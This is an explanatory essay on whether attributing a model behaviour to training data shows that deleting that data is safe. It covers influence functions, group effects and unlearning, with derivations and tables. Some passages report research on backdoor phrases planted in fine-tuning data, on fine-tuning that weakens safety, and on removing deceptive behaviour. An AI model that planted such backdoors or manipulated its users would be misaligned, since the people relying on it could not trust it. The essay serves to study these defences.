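# Why attributing a model capability to specific training data does not show that removing the data is safe

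## The inference from attribution to safe removal

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, the training corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) step by step so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. The model acquires its abilities from this text instead of having each one programmed in. Researchers call such an ability, for example translating, writing code or persuading a customer to buy something, a capability. A social capability is one that a model uses with people, such as persuading them, judging the tone of a message, recognising abuse or inferring what someone believes.

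Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a broad corpus. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) puts the corpus of a leading 2024 model at around 100 billion examples. The fine-tuning collection that *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) analyses has 939,343.

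When a model does something unwelcome, an obvious remedy is to find and delete the documents it learned this from. Reddy and colleagues, who study how fine-tuning on harmless-looking data weakens a model's safety, write that "if we can find the examples responsible, we can remove them before training." When they deleted the 20% of examples most closely aligned with unsafe answers, attacks on the resulting models succeeded up to 22% less often, and other capabilities remained largely intact. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports that retraining without just 30 examples produced safer models. Such results can lead people to assume that once the documents are found, deleting them needs little further thought.

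### The counterfactual question

All attribution concerns what a model would be like if its developers had trained it without certain documents. Only retraining the model without them can establish this directly, and retraining is expensive. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that testing every document separately would require one full training run per document. For the largest models, even a single run is often infeasible. *Position* (2026), a paper on the vocabulary of machine unlearning, adds that the original training pipeline and the records of where the data came from may no longer be available.

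An attribution score is an estimate of how much one training document contributes to a chosen output or behaviour of a model, called the target behaviour. The target must be measurable, and is usually the probability that the model gives to a particular piece of text. For example, a researcher studying manipulation would collect a sample of manipulative messages and score each document in the corpus by how much it raises their probability. The supporting region is the part of the corpus that attribution identifies as the source of the behaviour.

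Researchers have three main ways of locating such support.

- Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. They work from the finished model and its gradients (the directions in which each example pushes the weights), so they need no retraining.
- A datamodel is a simple function, usually linear, that predicts a model's output from the list of training examples that went into it. Researchers fit it by training models on many different subsets of the data, over 100,000 of them in the case that Cheng and colleagues cite, which makes the method impractical for large language models.
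- A leave-out experiment trains a model again without certain data and compares it with a model trained on everything. When Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, took sentences with words like "anymore", which need a negation, out of a corpus of 5.6 billion word fragments, accuracy on a test of that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to guessing.

Of these three methods, only the leave-out experiment directly measures the effect of deleting the data. The other two estimate it in advance, and some scores used in practice are not even estimates of that effect. Reddy and colleagues rank examples by plain gradient similarity and omit the correction that a proper influence estimate needs, because for ranking they do not need "predictions of the loss change caused by removing an example." Their evidence that the removal helped came from training models on the remaining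 data.

### An invented example: 10,000 documents out of 10 million

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a developer has a model trained on 10 million documents that occasionally writes manipulative messages. It makes up a deadline to hurry a customer, or plays on a donor's guilt. Attribution traces this behaviour to a supporting region of 10,000 documents, made up of sales letters, threads from negotiation forums and reports of scams. The region is only 0.1% of the corpus, so deleting it seems to be a way to remove the behaviour while losing little else.

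Text that could teach a model to manipulate could also teach it to recognise manipulation and to show ordinary tact. A scam report typically quotes the swindler's message, then explains how the trick worked and what should have made the victim suspicious. Negotiation forums contain a lot of advice on how to turn down an offer without insulting the person who made it. Sales letters include many that are pushy and many that are merely polite.

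There is some evidence for each part of that guess. Developers train manipulation detectors on manipulative dialogue, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) generates more of it from existing dialogues. A detector also needs harmless examples for comparison. *MentalManip* (2024) tested three models, all old by now, on 899 dialogues without manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 312 of them manipulative, and two Llama-2 models labelled 895 and 879. A model that labels nearly everything manipulative has not learned to recognise manipulation. It would have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion of the kind that fills negotiation forums.

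The closest precedent is toxicity filtering. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining corpus made a model worse at both generating and identifying it.

The evidence for tact is more indirect. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 models on tasks about other people's mental states and on tasks about what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Accuracy on the two correlated at 0.68, and a model's score on mental states predicted its grasp of implied meaning better than its general command of language did. They take these results, together with experiments on the models' internal units, as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share machinery. But shared machinery does not establish that both abilities were learned from the same documents. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation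 in large language models* (2025) lists testing which kinds of pretraining text improve reasoning about other minds as an experiment still to do. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the region teaches tact.

### Four conditions for a safe removal

Deleting a whole supporting region is a targeted removal, as opposed to deleting documents at random. Such a removal is safe if four things hold when the developer compares the new model with one trained on the full corpus:

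1. The target behaviour falls by about as much as the developer intended.
2. Other capabilities stay within a margin stated beforehand.
3. No new unwanted behaviour appears.
4. The result survives further training.

The word "intended" in the first condition covers two different aims, which *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates. Untraining removes the influence of particular examples, while unlearning removes the whole behaviour that those examples represent. A person who wants her data out of a model is asking for untraining, and retraining without her data satisfies that request by definition, whatever the model can still do. The developer in the example wants to remove manipulation, which requires unlearning. Deleting 10,000 documents certainly untrains them, but whether it also unlearns manipulation depends on the rest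 of the corpus.

The second and third conditions both concern side effects, which are changes that a removal causes in any behaviour other than the target. The second requires measuring known capabilities against a limit, such as a loss of at most two points on a test of spotting scams. Those capabilities should include social skills. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) observes that an assistant that can't keep a surprise or stay in character has lost something its users value, and argues for reporting that loss alongside the deception rates.

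The third condition is harder to check because nobody knows in advance where to look. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes an automated search for differences between an ordinary model and a version fine-tuned to suppress Harry Potter. The search found almost no differences on questions about the model's persona or on a truthfulness test. But when given the openings of sentences about particular entities, the fine-tuned model more often left blanks, made up vague details or assigned people the wrong roles. The effect was mild, but a tester who used only the persona questions and the truthfulness test would have missed it.

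Almost all pretrained models are trained further, and this can undo a removal. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on 400 examples brought the success rate of attacks on its treated model back up to about 40%. In the work on deceptive behaviour, a few dozen examples could undo the removal. Both methods alter a finished model. One would expect a model that never saw the documents to be more resistant, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found this for text related to biological threats. It also hypothesizes that filtering gives lasting protection against precise scientific knowledge but not against propensities such as toxicity, which a model can display without any particular knowledge. Manipulation looks much more like toxicity than like biochemistry, so if the hypothesis is right, filtering may not give lasting protection against it.

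These demands are reasonable for a removal study. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of pretraining data and reported the drop in medical capability, any loss of benign capabilities, the robustness of the result, and whether developers could still align the models on medical topics.

### Six premises

"Attribution found the region, so deleting it is safe" is a short sentence with a good deal missing from it. Written out, the inference needs the following premises:

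1. Each document's score is right for a small change in that document's weight.
2. The effect of a small change extrapolates to full deletion.
3. The effects of single documents sum to the effect of the group.
4. The rest of the corpus does not supply the same behaviour.
5. The effect on the target behaviour is a sufficient guide to the effects on everything else.
6. What holds for one training run or one model size holds for the model that the developer is going to build.

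An influence function gives a local estimate, valid for small changes around the trained model. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, call it first-order, meaning that it extrapolates in a straight line from the current model. The estimate can start in the right direction and still become inaccurate as the change grows, so the argument needs two separate premises. Neither is secure. Zhu and Cangelosi's review records disagreements between influence estimates and actual retraining even when only one example is removed. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misattribution could lead people to remove the wrong data, since a document may score highly for a feature that merely accompanies the relevant one. In the example, that feature might be the brisk tone of a sales letter. *Influence functions measure small changes, not whole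 removals* tests premises 1 and 2.

Going from one letter to 10,000 documents requires an additive estimate, which gives a group the sum of its members' scores. Tailor and colleagues explain that this is appealing because a researcher can compute each score once and then assess a group of any size by addition. But addition ignores all interaction between documents, so it counts near-copies of one letter, for instance, over and over. *Why the effects of single documents do not add up* deals with premise 3.

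Datamodels don't rely on small changes, since they are based on real training runs with real deletions. But researchers usually fit and check them on random subsets. Randomly deleting 0.1% of the invented corpus would remove only about ten of the 10,000 documents in the supporting region. Accurate predictions for such deletions are weak evidence about the effect of removing all 10,000. *Datamodels and benchmarks built on random subsets* discusses this problem for premises 2 and 3.

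Even if the arithmetic is right, the model may still learn manipulation elsewhere, from novels, political speeches or divorce advice. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of removing one star and two circles from a dataset of shapes. The retrained model gets the star wrong because few other stars remain, but it still gets the circles right because many other circles remain. Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar when they tested 601 facts for which their corpus held reasonable evidence. They removed the sentences that contained both names from a learned fact, along with many that contained just one of the names. Accuracy dropped by only 3.7 points, from 18.8%, though the drop may have been small partly because their filter missed some mentions.

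Premise 4 therefore depends on how much the rest of the corpus contributes to a skill, compared with what the skill's own examples add. Very general capabilities, which could well include persuasion, may have no natural set of documents to delete. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of unlearning.

If premise 5 fails, removing the data damages the model, whereas a failure of premise 4 only wastes the developer's effort. The scores in the example measure contributions to manipulative messages, so a scam report can score high even if it is also the most useful text in the corpus for learning to spot fraud. The developer could compute separate scores for spotting fraud and for tact, but these would cover only the capabilities that somebody thought to include. *Side effects on capabilities that were not scored* and *Removing toxic text and writing about AI: effects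 on social behaviour* both bear on premise 5.

Premise 6 is easy to overlook because much of the theory assumes it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes classical attribution as treating training as deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same model. Real training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, which are collectively called the seed. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed and small models, and they list both as limitations. Model size matters because an effect measured on a small model can be the wrong size for a large one, as Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering medical text became more effective as models grew suggests. *Retraining as the test: randomness, model size and controls* discusses this premise.

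The premises cover the four conditions unevenly. The first four all support the claim that the target behaviour will fall, while premise 5 alone has to cover both kinds of side effect. No premise deals specifically with survival under further training, unless "the model that the developer is going to build" in premise 6 includes all its later fine-tuning. That reading would be hard to support with an influence score, because Cheng and colleagues regard standard influence functions as fundamentally inapplicable to training in several stages.

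If a premise is false, the attribution scores have not shown that the removal is safe, but it may still be safe. The developer could delete the region, retrain and find all four conditions met. *Cases where removal guided by attribution worked* covers removals that succeeded and how much of the evidence for their success came from the scores rather than the retraining.

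## Influence functions measure small changes, not whole removals

Influence functions are a statistical tool from the 1970s for measuring how much a single observation affects an estimate. Their short derivation shows how a score for a small change becomes a prediction about deleting the observation.

### From extra weight to a score

Suppose a developer trains a model on $n$ documents. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ predicts document $z$. The developer tries to find the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss $R(\theta)$ over all the documents.

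The gradient of a loss, $\nabla L$, has one entry per weight, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. At $\hat\theta$ the gradient of the average loss is zero, because otherwise some small adjustment to the weights would still lower it. The Hessian, $H$, is the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and therefore how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The more steeply the loss curves in a given direction, the less a small change to the training data moves the weights in that direction.

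Now give one document $z$ a little extra weight, $\varepsilon$. Training then settles on slightly different weights:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

At this new minimum the gradient must again be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon))=0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$, and then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, gives

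$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The inverse Hessian converts the document's gradient into a change in the weights, which is large in directions that the training data constrain only weakly.

The developer cares about a target behaviour, not about the weights themselves. Let $f(\theta)$ be a measure of that behaviour, such as the model's loss on a sample of manipulative messages. By the chain rule,

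$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

This is the attribution score. If $f$ is a loss, a negative score means that extra weight on the document makes the model better at producing the text in question.

Each document has weight $1/n$ in the average loss, so deleting one means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$. The usual estimate of the deletion's effect is therefore the score multiplied by $-1/n$. But the score is the slope at $\varepsilon=0$, so this estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way from $0$ to $-1/n$. For one document in ten million, that step is tiny and the assumption is usually harmless.

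The estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores multiplied by the same $-1/n$. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as removing an infinitesimal amount of each member's training weight and extrapolating linearly to removing all of it. The Hessian stays fixed during the extrapolation. This causes errors when the group is large, because the Hessian still includes the deleted documents' contribution to the curvature that limits how far the model's parameters move.

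### Estimating a mean

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a model with a single weight, $\theta$, that learns the average of some numbers. If the loss on each number $x$ is $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, the average loss is smallest when $\theta$ equals the mean of the data. The gradient for each number is $\theta-x$, and the Hessian is 1.

If a group makes up a share $a$ of the data and its mean differs from the overall mean by $d$, adding up its influence scores gives an estimated shift of size $a\cdot d$ in the overall mean when the group is deleted. Recomputing the mean from the remaining numbers gives the true size of the shift, $a\cdot d/(1-a)$.

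| Share deleted | Estimated shift | True shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001d | 0.001001d |
| 25% | 0.25d | 0.33d |
| 50% | 0.5d | d |
| 90% | 0.9d | 9d |

The estimate misses a factor of $1/(1-a)$ because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset. Removing the group reduces the curvature of the loss from 1 to $1-a$, so the same gradient moves the weight further. The error is negligible when $a$ is 0.1%, but at 90% the estimate is only a tenth of the actual change.

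The size of the error depends on the removed group's share of the data that determines a given weight, not its share of the whole corpus. In the invented case of the manipulative model, the supporting region was 10,000 documents out of 10 million, or 0.1%, which seems to put the developer in the safe top row of the table. But suppose one weight responds only to text about putting pressure on a reluctant person, and only 11,111 documents in the corpus contain any. If the 10,000 documents in the supporting region are among them, the region's share is 90%, and the estimate is again ten times too small.

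Real models don't have a separate weight for each topic, but they have combinations of weights that few documents constrain, and the same arithmetic applies to those. Koh and colleagues derive a version of it for groups made of copies of one example, where the influence estimate must be divided by a factor like $1-a$. The correction is large when few of the remaining examples point in the same direction as the deleted ones.

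Attribution aims to find the documents that a behaviour depends on. The more completely it finds them, the larger their share of the relevant evidence, and the less accurately an influence function predicts the effect of removing them. If those documents supply all of the evidence, the formula still predicts a shift of $d$, but nothing in the remaining corpus would determine the weight. The weight would depend on its initial value or on any built-in preference for small weights.

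### Logistic regression as the best case

Koh and colleagues tested group estimates on real data using logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up an example's weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Logistic regression suits influence functions well because, with a small penalty on large weights (regularisation), its loss has one minimum, ordinary software can find it, and the Hessian is small enough to calculate.

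The main experiments used five datasets, each with 1,800 to 55,000 training examples, covering hospital readmissions, spam, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each dataset, the researchers constructed 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They were trying to make the estimates fail, so most of the groups were coherent. Some shared a feature value, some formed clusters, and some consisted of the examples with the most positive or most negative influence on a test case. They also included random groups for comparison. They then retrained the classifier without each group and compared the actual effect with the predicted one.

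The predictions put the groups in nearly the right order. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.89 and 0.99 across the datasets and the three outcomes measured: the prediction on a test example, the loss on it, and the loss on the deleted examples. But the sizes of the predicted effects were often badly wrong. Influence systematically underestimated the actual effect, as it does for the mean, except that it did not reliably do so when deleting a group was predicted to lower the loss on a test example.

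To find the source of the error, Koh and colleagues compared influence with a one-step Newton approximation, which uses the same gradients but recalculates the Hessian for the remaining data. For the mean, this approximation gives the exact answer. On the real datasets, its results were very close to those of retraining in most cases, though less so for the hospital data. Most of the error in the influence estimates therefore came from the outdated Hessian. But the Newton approximation requires computing and inverting a new Hessian for each group, and a group's score is no longer the sum of its members' scores.

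Influence functions also ranked naturally occurring groups well. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by paid crowdworkers, the predicted and actual effects of removing one worker's examples correlated at 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre. One worker's examples could improve the classifier on some genres and make it worse on others, so even a correct ranking applies only to the target it was computed for.

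Koh and colleagues also proved that the correlation need not hold. On synthetic data, they constructed groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton approximation have opposite signs. They showed that the estimated effect on a test example can be zero even when the Newton approximation is large. They could not explain why the correlation held so much better on real data than the theory guaranteed, and they left open whether it would hold for neural networks.

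Even so, these results are the strongest support for using influence functions when removing whole groups. A developer with 50 possible regions to delete and a budget for three retraining runs could sensibly use the ranking to pick the first three to test. The correlation is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the largest groups in the experiment were 100 times the size of the smallest. Larger groups tend to have larger effects on any measure, which probably accounts for some of the agreement.

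A ranking can't show whether a removal is safe, because safety depends on the size of the effects. If influence predicts that scam-spotting will lose one point, the true loss could be 1.1 points or 10. Koh and colleagues suggest that influence may serve in practice as an approximate lower bound on the effect. If so, the removal should reduce the target behaviour at least as much as predicted, but it could also do more damage than predicted to everything the developer wants to keep. Showing that the removal is safe requires an upper bound on that damage.

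### A correction, and what it leaves uncorrected

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction that takes little extra compute. The method adds up the Newton approximations for deleting each example on its own. In logistic regression, this means dividing each influence estimate by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the constraint on the weights in that example's direction comes from the example itself. A leverage of 0.5 doubles the estimate. The developer still needs only one score per document and can still add the scores to estimate the effect of removing a group.

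They tested the correction on five classification tasks with images, emails and sound recordings, deleting random or clustered groups of examples that made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The corrected estimates were much closer to the results of retraining in every task, while the ordinary estimates were typically too small. They also added a wrongly labelled picture to the training set, such as a car labelled as a truck, and estimated the effect of removing it. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate this effect too, so the extrapolation can fail even for a single example. The extrapolation works well when training examples greatly outnumber the model's weights and gets worse as the two numbers approach each other.

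The correction also partly explains why Koh and colleagues found such good rankings. If all examples have similar leverage, ordinary influence underestimates every group by a similar factor and preserves their order, but the order can change when leverage varies. Rubinstein and Hopkins used logistic regression, which is supposed to be the easy case, on 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They found that different ways of choosing the groups produced different relationships between predicted and actual effects, and that ordinary influence put the groups in the wrong order.

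In the example of the mean, the correction would hardly help the developer with the 10,000 documents. When 11,111 documents bear on a question equally, each has a leverage of 1/11,111, and dividing by one minus that changes the estimate by about 0.01%. The corrected estimate for deleting 90% of them is still about 0.9d, when the true shift is 9d. The method adjusts for each document's own leverage but ignores the joint leverage of the group. *Why the effects of single documents do not add up* covers this problem.

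Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the gap between their estimate and the full Newton approximation, but the bound grows with the square of the number of deleted examples and doesn't apply to large groups. They tested their method only on logistic regression, and they note that even the single Hessian inversion it needs may be infeasible for very large models.

### What changes in a neural network

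The derivation relies on assumptions that neural networks, including language models, often don't meet. It assumes a unique minimum, but a large network can fit its training data about equally well with many different weights, and the weights it ends up with depend on where training started. The derivation also differentiates an equation that sets the gradient of the average loss to zero. Developers usually stop training before it reaches any minimum, so the gradient isn't zero and the equation is false.

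The Hessian is also hard to invert. It has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries. Away from a minimum, it may also have directions in which the loss curves downwards, or no inverse at all. Researchers therefore substitute the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as if they changed linearly with the weights and has no directions of downward curvature. They then add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal to guarantee that an inverse exists. This step, known as damping, has the effect of penalising movement of the weights away from their present values. The resulting matrix is still too large to invert directly, so researchers have to approximate further. Zhu and Cangelosi review two common methods, LiSSA, which approaches the answer through many small random steps, and EK-FAC, which breaks the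 matrix into smaller factors layer by layer.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each of several factors contributes to the gap between influence estimates and retraining. They trained a range of networks, deleted one random training example at a time, and moved from full retraining to the influence estimate one change at a time. Most of the gap came from starting with the finished model instead of from scratch, from damping, and from training that had not converged. The linear extrapolation and the approximate matrix inversion mattered much less, at least when only one example was deleted.

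They concluded that influence functions in neural networks fairly accurately estimate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one starts from the trained model and looks for new weights that make it worse at predicting the deleted example, keep its predictions on the training data close to what they were, and stay near the old weights. For networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the table gives the rank correlations between influence estimates and three possible standards.

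| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual figures are noisy, with only 20 deletions per network, but the estimates clearly track the PBRF and have almost no relation to retraining from scratch. Removing one image out of thousands has a very small effect, easily lost among other differences between training runs. *Retraining as the test: randomness, model size and controls* discusses an interpretation of influence that allows for this. Bae and colleagues point out that many uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not require a match with retraining, and they reject the common description of influence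 functions as "fragile".

That defence is reasonable for finding suspicious examples, but not for deleting a region of the training data. A developer who removes 10,000 documents will retrain, and nothing in the retraining will keep the new model's predictions close to the old one's. The PBRF keeps them close by definition. It describes how the model would change if it got worse at the deleted text while otherwise changing as little as possible, but the developer needs to find out whether everything else does stay the same. A small predicted side effect may therefore be a result of how the PBRF is defined.

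Influence functions also match the PBRF less closely as more data is deleted. When Bae and colleagues deleted larger percentages of a small digit-recognition network's training data, the error from linear extrapolation rose sharply, and so did the difference between retraining from the finished model and retraining from scratch.

More recent results for groups are slightly better. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) estimated how deleting random groups of 1% to 30% of the training data would affect three image classifiers, two of them neural networks. Summed influence ranked the groups accurately, but its predictions of the size of the effects improved once the researchers accounted for the curvature that the deleted group itself contributes. Summed influence omits this curvature, as Koh and colleagues had found. However, Choi and colleagues compared their estimates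 with the PBRF and used random groups, which is an easier test than predicting the effect of a targeted removal followed by retraining.

Researchers who apply influence functions to language models have largely accepted this reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF and the damped Gauss–Newton Hessian. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a response to the original formulation's poor performance in practice. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces a model's grammatical preferences to its training sentences, treats an influence score as the response to giving a sentence more weight, "rather than a direct prediction of retraining without it."

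### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence functions can identify the training data behind a language model's behaviour. The functions performed poorly in most settings.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral, two older models with about seven billion weights each. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then gave the fine-tuned model a test prompt and used each attribution method to estimate which fine-tuning examples most influenced the response. Two of the methods, LiSSA and DataInf, use an approximate Hessian. A third compares gradients without a Hessian. For comparison, they included representation matching, which uses no gradients and instead selects training examples that produce similar internal activity in the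 model.

Each method was tested on three tasks. In the first, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with varying numbers of harmless ones, and a method succeeded if it traced a harmful response to a harmful example. In the second, it had to trace a response to training examples of the same category, such as the same emotion or type of arithmetic problem. In the third, it had to find training examples containing the same backdoor, a phrase that someone planted in the training data to make the model misbehave. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind. Each range covers both models, and the ranges in the middle column also cover the three gradient-based methods.

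| Task | Gradient-based methods | Representation matching |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 82.5–95.0% | 97.5–100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–21.2% | 96.0–97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7–43.8% | 88.5–92.2% |
| Grammatical transformations | 14.0–54.1% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems | 94.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, one phrase | 72.0–82.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, five phrases | 16.3–42.6% | 95.7–100% |

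The gradient-based methods did well when the right examples were plentiful or easy to distinguish, and badly otherwise. In one case DataInf traced instructions for insider trading to an example about recycling paper.

Li and colleagues assume that examples of the same kind as the response are the most influential, but they do not delete anything to check, which is an important gap in the design. The recycling example was also a list of methods, so it could conceivably have helped the model produce a list of steps. For the category tasks, they did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected. Representation matching produced the better models for emotions and grammatical transformations, while all the methods did about equally well for arithmetic. That fits their assumption, since arithmetic was also the task in which every method usually found the right category, although selecting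 data to keep is a different test from selecting data to delete.

The assumption is better supported for the harmful examples. Attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 90.48% of the time after fine-tuning on the mixed data, but only 0.48% of the time after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. The harmful examples clearly made the difference, yet when they made up 8% of the data, the gradient-based methods almost never ranked one first for that model. Premise 1, that each document's score is right for a small change in its weight, therefore looks doubtful here, even before anyone extrapolates to deletion.

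One of three explanations Li and colleagues propose is that when damping is large compared with the Hessian, the inverse is close to a constant, so the influence score becomes a plain comparison of gradients. Their results on Mistral fit this, since LiSSA and the method without a Hessian perform almost identically on every task. They also found that the rankings were unstable during fine-tuning, which makes it unclear when a developer should compute the scores.

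The explanation they consider most fundamental is less convincing. They observe that fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless data moved the weights by about the same distance, 0.13, although only the harmful data affected safety. They infer that influence functions fail because changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour. But the chain rule in the derivation accounts for the direction in which the weights move, through the gradient of the target, so the formula allows two movements of equal length to have completely different effects on $f$.

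The best defense of influence functions is that Li and colleagues tested crude approximations. They did not include EK-FAC, which has a much smaller error than LiSSA in large models, according to Zhu and Cangelosi's analysis. Plain gradient comparison has also led to useful removals in Reddy and colleagues' work on unsafe answers. Bae and colleagues' argument is a weaker defense, because they said influence functions remain suitable for finding influential examples, which is the use Li and colleagues tested.

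Representation matching would not have found enough of the harmful data either. A developer who wants to delete the source of a behaviour has to find nearly all of it, not just one correct match. Li and colleagues also measured how many of the 20 harmful examples appeared among each method's 20 highest-ranked ones. With 8% harmful data on Mistral, the average was about two for the gradient-based methods and about three for representation matching, although its top match was correct 96% of the time. Deleting the 20 highest-ranked examples for a typical prompt would therefore have left most of the harmful data in the training set, whichever kind of method was used. Combining the rankings from many prompts would probably find more.

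## Why the effects of single documents do not add up

Even if a developer knew the exact effect of deleting each document in a region on its own, the sum of those effects could be far from the effect of deleting all the documents together. Premise 3 assumes that the two are equal.

### Two toy cases

Suppose a corpus contains two regions, A and B, that are relevant to one skill, and a model trained on both scores 100 on a test of that skill. The table gives the model's score for each possible corpus in two cases, one where either region alone is enough to teach the skill and one where the model needs both.

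| Regions in the corpus | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 100 | 0 |
| B only | 100 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When either region is enough for the skill, deleting only A or only B does not lower the score. Adding these two effects gives a predicted loss of zero for deleting both, but the model actually loses the whole skill. When the model needs both regions, deleting either one lowers the score by 100 points, so each appears to account for the whole skill. Adding the effects then gives a predicted loss of 200 points, when the true loss is 100.

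For the developer with the manipulative model, the skill might be spotting fraud, with scam reports as region A and the warnings in negotiation forums as region B. Each deletion would look harmless when tested separately because the other region would still teach the skill, but the developer plans to delete both.

### Leverage and amplification

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out such interactions exactly for linear regression, a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of an example's features. The results depend on each example's leverage, $h$, the quantity behind Rubinstein and Hopkins's correction. In linear regression, it is how far the model's prediction for an example moves when the example's own recorded value moves by one unit. If $x_i$ holds the features of example $i$ and $X$ is the table of all the examples' features, then

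$$h_i=x_i^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x_i$$

As in that correction, the effect of deleting one example is its influence estimate, $v$, divided by $1-h$. When the dataset contains $c$ identical copies of the example, each with leverage $h$, the true effect of deleting them all is $cv/(1-ch)$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{effect of deleting all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of deleting one copy}}=\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

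If the single effects added up, this ratio would equal $c$. It is always larger, as these values for five copies show.

| Leverage of each copy | Joint leverage of all five | Group effect ÷ single effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 17 |
| 0.18 | 0.90 | 41 |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 81 |

When each of five copies has a leverage of 0.18, deleting one changes little because the other four still constrain the prediction. Deleting all five removes 90% of the constraint and has 41 times the effect of deleting one. This ratio grows without limit as the copies' joint leverage approaches 1. Hu and colleagues call this amplification, and they expect it for clusters of similar examples as well as exact copies.

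Amplification also explains the tenfold error in the example where 10,000 documents supply 90% of the relevant text. The estimate for each document is almost perfect, so the whole error comes from adding the estimates together.

### Cancellation

For two different examples, $i$ and $j$, the exact effect of deleting both is

$$A_{ij}=\frac{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)(A_i+A_j)+h_{ij}C_{ij}}{(1-h_i)(1-h_j)-h_{ij}^2}$$

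$A_i$ and $A_j$ are the effects of deleting example $i$ alone and example $j$ alone. The cross-leverage $h_{ij}$ is how far the prediction for one example moves when the recorded value of the other changes by one unit. The term $C_{ij}$ combines each example's features with the model's error on the other example. If the cross-leverage is zero, the formula reduces to $A_i+A_j$, so the effects add up. Otherwise the denominator shrinks, which amplifies the combined effect, and the term $h_{ij}C_{ij}$ can be negative. When it is negative enough, deleting both examples has a smaller effect than deleting one of them, which Hu and colleagues call cancellation.

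A small example based on the construction in their proofs shows how this happens. Five points at $x=-2,-1,0,1,2$ have the values −30, 0, 0, 0 and −60. A straight line fitted to them predicts the value at $x=\tfrac23$.

| Points deleted | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22 | |
| Left end (−2) | −18 | +4 |
| Right end (2) | 3 | +25 |
| Neighbour of the right end (1) | −31 | −9 |
| Both ends | 0 | +22 |
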